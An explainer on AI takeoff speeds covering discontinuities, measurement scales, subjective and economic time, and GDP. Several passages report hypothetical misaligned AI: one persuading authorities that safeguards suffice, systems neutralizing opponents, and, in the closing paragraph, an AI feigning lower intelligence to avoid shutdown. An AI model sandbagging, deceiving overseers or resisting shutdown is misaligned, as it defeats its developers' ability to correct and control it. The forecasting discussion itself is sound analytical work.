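Discontinuities often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a discontinuity in AI should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend.

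The survey included two measures of AI progress and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was accuracy in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

Ten years is also a high threshold for a takeoff that may last only two or three. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano estimates that a jump like that of the Go program AlphaGo is worth a few years of progress. The survey's threshold would exclude a jump of that size, even though such a jump could cover a whole takeoff. Christiano attributes these jumps to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He doesn't expect one in AI generally, because companies will already be spending heavily on it.

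Researchers also disagree about whether past technologies can serve as a baseline for AI. In Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rohin Shah supposes that one past technology in 20 made a sudden leap in something people cared about. Shah would start with a 5 percent chance that AI will make such a leap and adjust it for anything unusual about AI. Nuclear weapons, for example, relied on entirely new physics, but Shah sees nothing comparable in AI.

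Rob Bensinger replies that this argument is like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already let one species take over the world, so he thinks the history of steam engines and telescopes is almost useless for predicting what an artificial version would do. The survey is therefore more useful to people who expect advanced AI to be a larger version of current systems than to people who expect something different in kind.

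### Continuous with which past?

The researcher Matthew Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as people would have predicted from past progress, with no single project leaping far ahead of every earlier one. This definition allows progress to be quick. In 2014, for instance, one kind of AI could produce only crude black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 its pictures were almost photorealistic, but each research paper had improved only a little on the last.

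Barnett has also pointed out a difficulty with this definition. Technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so anyone who extrapolated from the 1700s would have underestimated progress in the 1800s. If Hanson is right that history consists of successive growth modes, the next mode would also break the trend.

How sharp a change looks depends on which past period it is judged against. Modern estimates, for example, imply that British output roughly tripled between 1800 and 1856. The table compares this with two forecasts that someone could have made in 1800 by assuming that earlier growth would continue.

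| Growth the forecaster extrapolates | Forecast for 1856, relative to 1800 | How far ahead of the forecast Britain was in 1856 |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 to 1800 | 1.6 times | 70 years |
| 1780 to 1800 | 2.3 times | 18 years |

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* begins its definition of "discontinuous" with a hyperbolic pattern in world output over the last 10,000 years. Even an enormous acceleration can be continuous if it fits that pattern. The early nineteenth century looks much more continuous to a forecaster who uses only the previous 20 years than to one who uses a longer history.

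The part of Barnett's definition about single projects is more robust. People can check whether one project is far ahead of the others by comparing it with its recent predecessors and rivals, without deciding how many centuries of history to extrapolate.

### Magnifying the curve

One critic of historical comparisons argues that any curve, including that of a hard takeoff, looks smooth if you zoom in far enough. If so, calling a takeoff smooth doesn't distinguish it from any other kind.

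The claim is true of anything that passes through all the intermediate levels. Grace notes that every increase in altitude is strictly continuous, since an object can't reach a height without passing through the heights below it. AI Impacts could find discontinuities in altitude only by choosing, somewhat arbitrarily, to measure it about once a year. The claim isn't true of the superconductor record, which jumped when researchers tested a new material. That step would still appear on a graph that showed every second of 1987.

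That choice can determine the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose that progress arrives at an even pace over five years, and researchers compare each measurement with the one before.

| How often they measure | Progress since the last measurement, at the old pace | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after five years | 100 years | 95 years |
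| Every year | 20 years | 19 years |
| Every month | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

With monthly measurements, there is no discontinuity of ten years or more, although the world has changed just as much.

A gradualist, someone who expects a smooth takeoff, can still make a strong claim by specifying both a time interval and a baseline rate of progress. For example, a gradualist could claim that no calendar year will bring more than five years of progress at the average pace of the 2010s. A single year that exceeded this limit would disprove the claim, even if progress within that year looked smooth when plotted over shorter intervals.

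### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky accepts that people can always find some continuous step in a technology's history, even when the technology's effects jump. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but it produced hardly any power.

A pile is a stack of uranium and graphite in which splitting atoms release neutrons, which can split more atoms. Its multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the previous one. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by 0.2 percent. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has fallen to about one 22,000th of its starting value in the first pile and grown about 22,000-fold in the second.

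*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the 1942 test of the first nuclear reactor. The physicist Enrico Fermi said that radioactivity would climb without levelling off once his team pulled a control rod out another twelve inches. Doing so raised the neutron multiplication factor to 1.0006, and radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

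The radioactivity in Fermi's pile increased smoothly from minute to minute, but there was a jump in how the pile's behaviour depended on its design. Fermi could predict the increase because he understood the physics. Someone who had only extrapolated from smaller piles would have expected the radioactivity to level off.

A gradualist can still argue that the approach to the threshold gives some warning. If the factor *k* is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so the output climbs steeply before the pile can sustain a chain reaction.

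Growth can also be slow just above the threshold. The number of neutrons takes about 6,900 generations to double at a factor of 1.0001, but only about 690 at 1.001. Christiano similarly expects that if an AI system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, there was one years earlier that could have done it in a month.

Yudkowsky answers that the weaker system might come only a month earlier, or an hour. The pile can't show how long the gap would be, because the time it spent near the threshold depended on how quickly Fermi's team moved the rod. For AI, the gap would depend on how quickly developers improve their systems and on whether such a threshold exists, which Christiano strongly doubts.

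The survey gives an example of gradual progress crossing a threshold. Planes had gradually been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first one that did averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than a century's worth of progress.

Yudkowsky also cites human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump as a side effect. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

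The survey gives this reply some support. Product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but not clearly an improvement in cost-effectiveness. However, only three trends measured overall value, and Grace notes that the researchers could more easily have missed discontinuities in those.

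### Changing the vertical scale

Whether progress looks smooth can also depend on the choice of vertical axis. In an example of Alexander's, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the AI's IQ follows a straight line. On an ordinary scale it curves upwards. If the axis measures social effects instead, the line is almost flat until it shoots up.

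Some properties of a takeoff stay the same when the scale changes.

| Property | In different units | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time between two events | Same | Same |
| Whether progress skips levels | Same | Same |
| How many years a jump is ahead of a given trend | Same | Same |
| Doubling time | Same | Different |
| Whether the line is straight or curved | Same | Different |

Switching the vertical axis to a logarithmic scale doesn't change the size of a discontinuity, because that size is a number of years, measured along the horizontal axis. In the invented example with the record of 250, the straight line since 1980 reaches 250 in 2010. On a logarithmic scale the line becomes a curve, but it still reaches 250 in 2010, so the jump is ten years ahead of it on either scale.

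A graph's scale can still influence which trend a researcher chooses. Someone who draws a straight line on a logarithmic graph is assuming exponential growth, which would reach 250 in 2006. The jump would then be only 6.4 years ahead of the trend.

The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an AI's score on an exam rises by one point a month and the pass mark is 60. A graph that shows only whether the AI passes will stay flat for years and then jump in a single month. A gradualist who predicts that scores will rise smoothly can be right even if the first pass has sudden effects, such as a licence to practise medicine.

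Doubling times don't make sense on every scale. Chess ratings, for example, predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change the predictions, but a program that gains 50 points a year would take 20 years longer to double its rating.

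## Economic time, political time and the time of faster minds

The unit on a graph's horizontal axis is also a choice. It is usually calendar years, but Baumann doubts that these are the best unit for a takeoff. If brain emulation or biological enhancement had already made the whole world move 20 times as fast, a takeoff would take far fewer years, though just as much would happen during it. Baumann thinks people want to know how much happens.

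One of his alternatives is economic time, which counts growth. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so an economic year is the time it takes to grow by about 3.5 percent. A takeoff in which the economy quadruples lasts 40 economic years, whether that takes four decades or four months. In general,

economic years = 20 × log₂(output at the end / output at the start)

The invented twelve-year takeoff, in which output grows 16-fold, lasts 80 economic years.

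A clock that counts growth can't show growth speeding up, but it can time other changes, such as the rise in AI's share of the economy from 10 to 90 percent. If AI output doubles every year while the rest of the economy stays constant, that rise takes 6.3 calendar years. Total output grows ninefold over that period, so the same rise takes 63 economic years.

But if AI output doubled every week, the rise would take about six weeks and still last 63 economic years, because total output would again grow ninefold. When AI produces all the growth, faster AI speeds up economic time just as much, so it can't shorten the takeoff in economic years. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic time. In this example that is true of any sufficiently rapid takeoff, and we can't infer from it how long people would have to react.

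Baumann acknowledges that economic time breaks down if growth is zero or negative, and assumes that any dips are temporary. If AI took over nine-tenths of existing work during 30 years in which output stayed flat, the takeoff would last zero years of economic time. If output halved instead, the takeoff would last minus 20 years of economic time.

The economy can also stand still while much else changes. English wages and population had returned to their 1300 levels by 1630, so an economic clock would hardly have moved over that period, even though England had broken with the Church of Rome.

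Baumann's other alternative, political time, would capture such changes, because it counts shifts in the relative power of individuals and institutions and in society's values. Ten political years contain ten times as much of this change as an average year does now. Baumann proposes no index of this change, so two observers could agree on every event of a takeoff and still disagree about how many political years it took.

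They could also disagree about how political change adds up. Suppose a takeoff shifts power ten times as far as a typical year does. If each year's shift goes in the same direction, ordinary politics would take ten years to shift power that far. But if political change is a random walk, in which each year's shift is as likely to undo the previous one as to extend it, the typical distance grows only with the square root of time, so ordinary politics would take about 100 years.

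Economic and political time may diverge during a takeoff. Baumann suggests that political change might lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth, while an economic collapse could cause much political change. He also thinks centuries of economic or political time could pass between the arrival of powerful AI and a lasting distribution of power. In an economy that doubled every month, 240 economic years would pass in one calendar year.

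### Infinitely many doublings in four years

An old argument uses subjective time, the time a mind experiences, to turn steady progress into an explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. Once AI systems as capable as people do that work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one calendar year. The following doublings take six months, three months and so on:

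2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four calendar years. By the researchers' own clock, nothing speeds up, because every doubling takes two years.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In principle, either could happen without the other. He thinks the laws of physics would eventually stop the series, but that it could still take machines far beyond human speed, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit.

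Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, works out a continuous version, in which researchers benefit from each small improvement as soon as they make it. With a doubling time of two subjective years, their speed after *t* calendar years is

speed = 2.9 / (2.9 − *t*)

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 2.9 years, somewhat earlier than the series does, because the researchers don't have to wait for a full doubling before they speed up. The same progress is exponential in subjective time and hyperbolic in calendar time.

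Yudkowsky points out that past improvements in computing fit two hypotheses equally well: computing power grows exponentially with the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun, or with the amount of time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. Historical data can't distinguish between them because human brains have always run at the same speed, so the two measures of time have never diverged. He prefers the second hypothesis because researchers' work causes the progress.

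*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) argues that if computers sped up a virtual society and its surroundings together, the inhabitants could detect the acceleration only by looking at the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, the outside world would seem to stop, and they would experience an infinite amount of subjective time in a finite amount of calendar time.

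### More researchers instead of faster ones

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, models a growing number of machine researchers instead of researchers who think ever faster:

d*c*/d*t* = *R*·*x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A*·*c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, including machines, relative to the human community alone, *x* is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff sets *A* so that the price of computing halves every four years if the community stays at its original size. If the community doubles, the price halves every two years.

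The model reaches infinity for any positive rate of spending. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

As in Yudkowsky's version, progress is steady when measured by work done instead of calendar time. Each halving of the price of computing takes the amount of work the original community would do in four years, but the calendar time shrinks because more researchers share that work.

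Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. Such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

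### When factories don't speed up

Yudkowsky's version makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the researchers, the people who buy the chips and the people who invest in the factories all run on the chips the researchers design. It also assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers, and that chips don't reach a physical limit. Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to illustrate feedback. He thinks it avoids the hard part of the problem because it considers only faster minds, not better ones, when somebody would soon try to make the researchers more intelligent.

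A pause in discovery wouldn't necessarily matter much to outsiders. If chips stopped improving for ten subjective years while the researchers ran at 64 times human speed, the delay would last about eight calendar weeks. Physical work that doesn't speed up is a greater obstacle. If each doubling of chip speed required 18 months of thinking, which gets faster, and six months of factory work, which doesn't, no doubling could take less than six months.

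| Doubling | Researchers' speed | Calendar time if all the work speeds up | Calendar time if factory work doesn't | Researchers' own time if factory work doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2 | 1 year | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Third | 4 | 6 months | 10.5 months | 3.5 years |
| Fifth | 16 | 6 weeks | 7 months | 9.5 years |
| Tenth | 512 | 1.4 days | 6 months | 258 years |

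With the fixed delay, progress in calendar time settles at one doubling every six months instead of exploding. That is still four times as fast as at the start, so an outsider would call the takeoff fast. The researchers would call it slow, because they experience centuries of waiting for each new chip and progress seems to them to be coming to a halt.

Yudkowsky allows that sensors and robots may be the bottleneck, and says that one should then use the rate at which they improve instead of the rate for chips. That would bring back the explosion only if sensors and robots improved quickly enough. Sandberg (2018) gives a reason to doubt that they would: computing is still far from its physical limits, but communication and sensing already work at the maximum possible speed.

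Robin Hanson objected in a comment that Yudkowsky's model was extremely stark and left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky marked the 1996 article as obsolete and no longer endorses its estimate of a singularity by 2021 or its argument from hardware trends. The arithmetic of the series is sound, but whether it describes a real takeoff depends on how much of the work can speed up.

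### A slow century inside a fast month

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains that think like the people they copy. The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. The economy doubles in less than a month, and the era of ems lasts a year or two. Hanson bases the doubling time and the length of the era partly on the past sequence of growth modes.

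If the economy doubles every month, its growth looks very different to minds that run at different speeds.

| Observer | Time for output to double, by the observer's own clock | Growth in a year of the observer's experience |
|---|---|---|
| A person today | 20 years | 3.5% |
| An em at human speed | 1 month | 4,096-fold |
| An em at 100 times human speed | 8.3 years | 8.7% |
| An em at 1,000 times human speed | 83 years | 0.8% |

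An em that runs at 1,000 times human speed lives 80 subjective years in 29 calendar days, during which economic output not quite doubles. Over 80 years at today's growth rate, a person sees output grow 16-fold. The typical em therefore experiences an economy that grows more slowly in subjective time than today's does for people, even though output doubles 240 times as fast in calendar time.

Hanson's estimate of the doubling time is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If output doubled every two weeks, the typical em would see it double about every 38 subjective years, which is still slower than people see today. An em's longer life affects the comparison more. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, ems will become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. At his estimated doubling time, an em would see output grow about 12-fold over 300 subjective years,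 or about 110 calendar days, which is close to the growth a person sees in a lifetime.

If the em era lasted two years, a typical em that lived through all of it would experience 2,000 years, about the time from the early Roman Empire to today. The slowest ems would hardly notice it. Hanson's middle estimate of their speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, at which the whole era would seem to last less than a hundredth of a second. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing an em down saves on computing but not on the memory that stores its mind, so slowing it further stops being worthwhile once memory becomes the main cost.

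Hanson attributes this economy's fast growth mainly to factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He counts the idea that ems' speed would greatly increase growth among the myths about economic growth. Running an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so the money that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed.

Ten thousand researchers working for one year would do as much thinking as a hundred working for a hundred years, but Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't make as much progress, because some work has to happen in sequence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively estimate that a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers speeds up research only about 30-fold.

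The difference matters for forecasts that count years of AI labour. In October 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher run at 57 times human thinking speed. Together they do about 1.6 million years of thinking in a month, but each copy does less than five years of it. The company's computers can still run only one month's worth of experiments in that time.

### A century in a decade

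One can also reverse the comparison with history by counting how many years of ordinary progress would fit into a short takeoff. In 1985, Solomonoff imagined relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. In their scenario, the first moon landing takes place in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

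MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause a similar acceleration. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade for progress to run at ten times the usual pace. The increase must be far more than tenfold because easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress if thinking were the only constraint.

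They acknowledge other constraints. Drug trials take time, some experiments have to follow others, and extra thinking is worth less without more laboratory equipment. They expect these limits to slow progress but not to prevent a century's worth of it in a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than particle physics, so the "century" is an average across fields.

A century of technology is also much less than a century of economic time. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that technology normally raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year, or by a factor of about 3.5 in a hundred years. In a century of economic time, output doubles every 20 years and so grows by a factor of 32. Output grows faster than productivity because the economy normally also gains workers and machines. Someone who takes "a century in a decade" to mean the growth in output since 1925 will therefore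 expect far more growth than the forecast implies.

### The clock of the person who decides

Baumann's objection to calendar time applies best to people who have sped up with the rest of the world. If legislators thought, debated and voted 20 times as fast, a law that now takes three years would take about eight weeks, and a takeoff one-twentieth as long would leave them just as much opportunity to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that history would follow the same course if every process in it accelerated equally.

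People whose brains haven't changed still think at the same speed in calendar time, so faster technology has the same effect on them as slower thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the century since 1925 at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Hutter makes the same point about any mind in a faster environment, which gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

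In the compressed century, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and far riskier course of action.

A faster adviser could help with only part of this problem. In those 20 minutes, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly 14 subjective days to study the ultimatum, longer than the real crisis lasted. But it would receive only 20 minutes' worth of news, and the president would have to understand its advice before the deadline. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may rest on too little data, and that people can lose control when they cannot follow rapid change.

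Kennedy could hand the decision to the em. The em's subjective time would then determine how carefully it could think, but the president would have given up control to gain that time. Competition could make this tempting even when it is unwise, and Sandberg lists competitive pressure as one way greater speed can reduce safety.

Competition also makes technological time important to people who can't speed up. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead equals five years of technology, but at 400 years of progress per calendar year, it equals two centuries. Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. A government that is behind would have to measure its rival's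 lead in years of technology, and the time it has left to deliberate in calendar months.

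## What is measured and who can see it

A government that judges a rival's lead in AI from economic statistics could badly underestimate that lead, because AI can improve long before it changes the economy. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore separates capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Impact takeoff is the time between AI having a significant effect on the world and having a transformative one. Davidson calls the economic effect significant when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, and transformative when AI makes the economy grow about ten times as fast.

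A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either kind can be fast while the other is slow. Regulations and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy and ease only over decades. Or more advanced AI might spread faster than earlier AI did, so that the effects of several years of progress arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic impact because of regulation until a system with the wrong goals suddenly disempowers humanity.

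The difference depends on how long each level of AI takes to have its effect:

length of impact takeoff = length of capability takeoff + delay at the end − delay at the start

The dates in this table are invented.

| | Regulation holds back the best AI | Better AI spreads faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable of a significant impact | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI capable of a transformative impact | 2031 | 2034 |
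| Delay before the significant impact | 2 years | 5 years |
| Delay before the transformative impact | 20 years | 2 years |
| Capability takeoff | 1 year | 4 years |
| Impact takeoff | 19 years (2032 to 2051) | 1 year (2035 to 2036) |

Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but also harder to forecast. He measures it by gross domestic product (GDP), because economic output tends to rise along with military power and technology. One of his measures is the time it takes for annual GDP growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Growth of 5 percent would suggest that something unusual is happening, and at 20 percent he expects people to struggle to keep up. For capability takeoff, he knows of no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems together can do. Most tests cover one system's performance on narrow tasks.

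Output can also respond weakly to better AI, because production still needs physical inputs, such as bricks for a house. In Davidson's model, even unlimited thinking would raise output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) find an even slower response. In their model, production needs many different tasks, and the ones that improve slowly, which they call weak links, limit total output. Based on how automation has affected the US economy, they estimate that output will be only 4 percent higher in 2040 than if growth had not accelerated, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be hard to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

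Jones and Tonetti also simulate one outcome in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in a finite time, and another in which people keep a few tasks forever and growth ends up slow. Output per person is very similar in both for the next 75 years, so someone who saw only that figure might never learn which path the economy was on. These results are very preliminary. They rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms have automated, and past automation may be a poor guide to AI that can do almost any task.

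*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* defines takeoff speed by the systems' intelligence alone. It attributes some of the confusion between capability and impact to the phrase "intelligence explosion", which makes people picture a physical explosion and expect sudden, massive disruption. The paper predicts less disruption from a hard takeoff because well-designed superintelligent systems would act with more information and skill. This prediction about impact could be wrong even if the definition is useful. For example, people might find a hundred well-planned changes in one week harder to live through than a few clumsy ones.

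### A point of no return before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP is a poor measure of when a takeoff happens and how fast it is. He thinks the point of no return matters most, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He expects that point will probably come before growth in world output noticeably accelerates, which he defines as reaching 9 percent a year or more.

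Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could give a political faction its power, but it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the world economy may require designing and testing products and building factories, which can take longer than a political or military takeover. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep their best AI to themselves during a cold war, so that it never reaches the market.

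If few people want stronger safeguards, an AI might not need to take over anything at first, because it could be enough to persuade the authorities that the existing safeguards work and that the critics are paranoid. Kokotajlo expects that many respected people would already be saying so.

He accepts that the point of no return could instead come at the same time as faster growth, or years later. Christiano discussed the argument with him and still expected growth to speed up first. AI products might take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions appeared. The disagreement is partly about whether companies can deploy one generation of AI before the next makes it obsolete.

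Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what the world is like in the period before the first major point of no return. He looks for five features:

- **Warning shots:** AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophe.
- **Heterogeneity:** The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being versions of the same model.
- **Risk awareness:** Many more people are worried about AI.
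- **Multipolarity:** Many projects are making progress, rather than only a few.
- **Craziness:** New technologies and other events have already made the world strange.

The more of these features there are, and the stronger they are, the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which this definition and the four-year test give different results.

In the first scenario, new technology takes several years to spread through the economy. Weaker AI systems earn a lot of money, there are many warning shots, and everyone is already alarmed by the time a dangerous system exists. That system then neutralizes its opponents before the earlier inventions have affected growth. By the time companies have deployed the robots and self-driving cars invented several years earlier, there are swarms of microscopic robots, and economic growth jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year. The takeoff is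 slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by the four-year test.

In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI. Each hour of its thought costs $10,000, or about $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes with little warning. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's definition but slow by the four-year test.

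Kokotajlo prefers a definition that captures what matters, even if it takes work to make it precise. His own is hard to use as a measure because its five features can conflict, for instance if there are many warning shots but only one leading project. The period it covers also ends at a moment that people may recognize only afterwards, if at all. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that are too unclear to rely on heavily, and suggests that people discuss which framing they are using before they argue within it.

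### When half the economy becomes almost free

Even if output did respond quickly to AI, its measured growth would depend on prices. Statisticians can't add cars to haircuts directly, so they add up what each is worth, and AI could change that very quickly.

Suppose an economy spends half its money on goods AI can make and half on everything else. Within a year, AI cuts the price of the goods it can make by a factor of 10 or 10,000. People keep spending half their money on each group, so they buy 10 or 10,000 times as much of the first and the same amount of the second.

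| Prices used to add up the goods | Growth in output if half the goods become 10 times cheaper | Growth if they become 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start of the year | 5.5 times | 5,000 times |
| Prices at the end of the year | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Chained prices | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Chaining means calculating growth over short steps, using the prices current at each step, and then linking the steps. The United States has used it since 1996. In the first column, output more than doubles within the year by two of the methods but not by the third. The choice of prices could therefore determine when the first one-year doubling happens and whether a takeoff passes the four-year test.

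Chaining doesn't help if people need the two kinds of goods in fixed proportions, as a household might need furniture and a home to put it in. The goods that haven't become cheaper then limit how much of anything people can buy. By all three methods, output grows 1.8 times after a tenfold fall in price and only 2.0 times after a 10,000-fold fall. One reader of Christiano's definition raised this problem because the world could have become much stranger in one case than in the other.

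*What do GDP growth curves really mean*, a post on LessWrong, argues that GDP mostly measures growth in the goods that technology has changed least. Measured US output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though the electronics people now own would have been unaffordable or impossible then. The post concludes that GDP could look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because there would probably still be some goods that AI hadn't made cheap.

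Ege Erdil objected in the comments that a fall in price doesn't show how important a good is. Nobody can buy 2058 vintage wine today at any price, and it will be cheap in 2058, but that won't make 2058 a revolutionary year. He argued that chained GDP correctly values each improvement by how much people value having a little more of the good. It fails mainly over long periods, because prices don't show how much better off people are overall.

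The two positions fit different cases. Chained output reflects much of the change if people buy far more of a good as it gets cheaper, as in the 100-fold growth in the table, but very little if they soon have enough of it. How much of an AI takeoff shows up in GDP therefore depends partly on how much more people buy of the things AI makes cheaper.

A product can also add less to GDP if it arrives suddenly. Another reader imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If it starts out expensive and slowly becomes cheaper, its early sales raise GDP a great deal. If it is almost free from the first day, people gain more, but it adds little to GDP, which might even fall as much of the health care industry closes. The reader concluded that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption".

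Whether growth counts as explosive also depends on who does the accounting. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls growth explosive when annual world output, as measured by statistical agencies, exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier level. Christiano's alien accountants, who would value research by its future benefits, might see explosive growth years before those agencies did. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander extends the idea to GDP "as measured by AIs" after they have wiped out humanity, when output could soar with no human statistician to record it.

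How much AI earns before it transforms the world, which Christiano considered the biggest question, could give earlier evidence. He adds in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* that spending on AI might be a more robust measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies mostly use their AI's output themselves instead of selling it. Competition can also make revenue understate AI's value. Yudkowsky points out in *Yudkowsky and Christiano* that rival companies may earn much less from a product than it is worth to their customers, and that improving the product may not do much to change this.

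### Inside and outside the laboratory

People may see different amounts of the same technology. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano replied that such models improve steadily as developers make them larger. Yudkowsky was comparing Codex with assistants already available to the public, and said he didn't mean OpenAI's earlier prototypes.

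A laboratory's staff can accurately describe progress as gradual while the public accurately describes it as sudden. If the laboratory's best system improves by 5 percent a month and the laboratory releases a new version once a year, its staff see twelve small gains, while the public sees one gain of about 80 percent. Christiano expected the usefulness of such systems to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release them.

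The gap could be much larger near the end of a takeoff. Yudkowsky expects the most dangerous system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything companies can sell. Outsiders who compared only finished products would then have no warning of it.

Insiders can also misjudge the speed of a takeoff. Alexander describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects its developers to switch it off when they learn how close it is, its best strategy is to appear less intelligent for a year. The developers would then see slow progress while the AI's real ability quadrupled.

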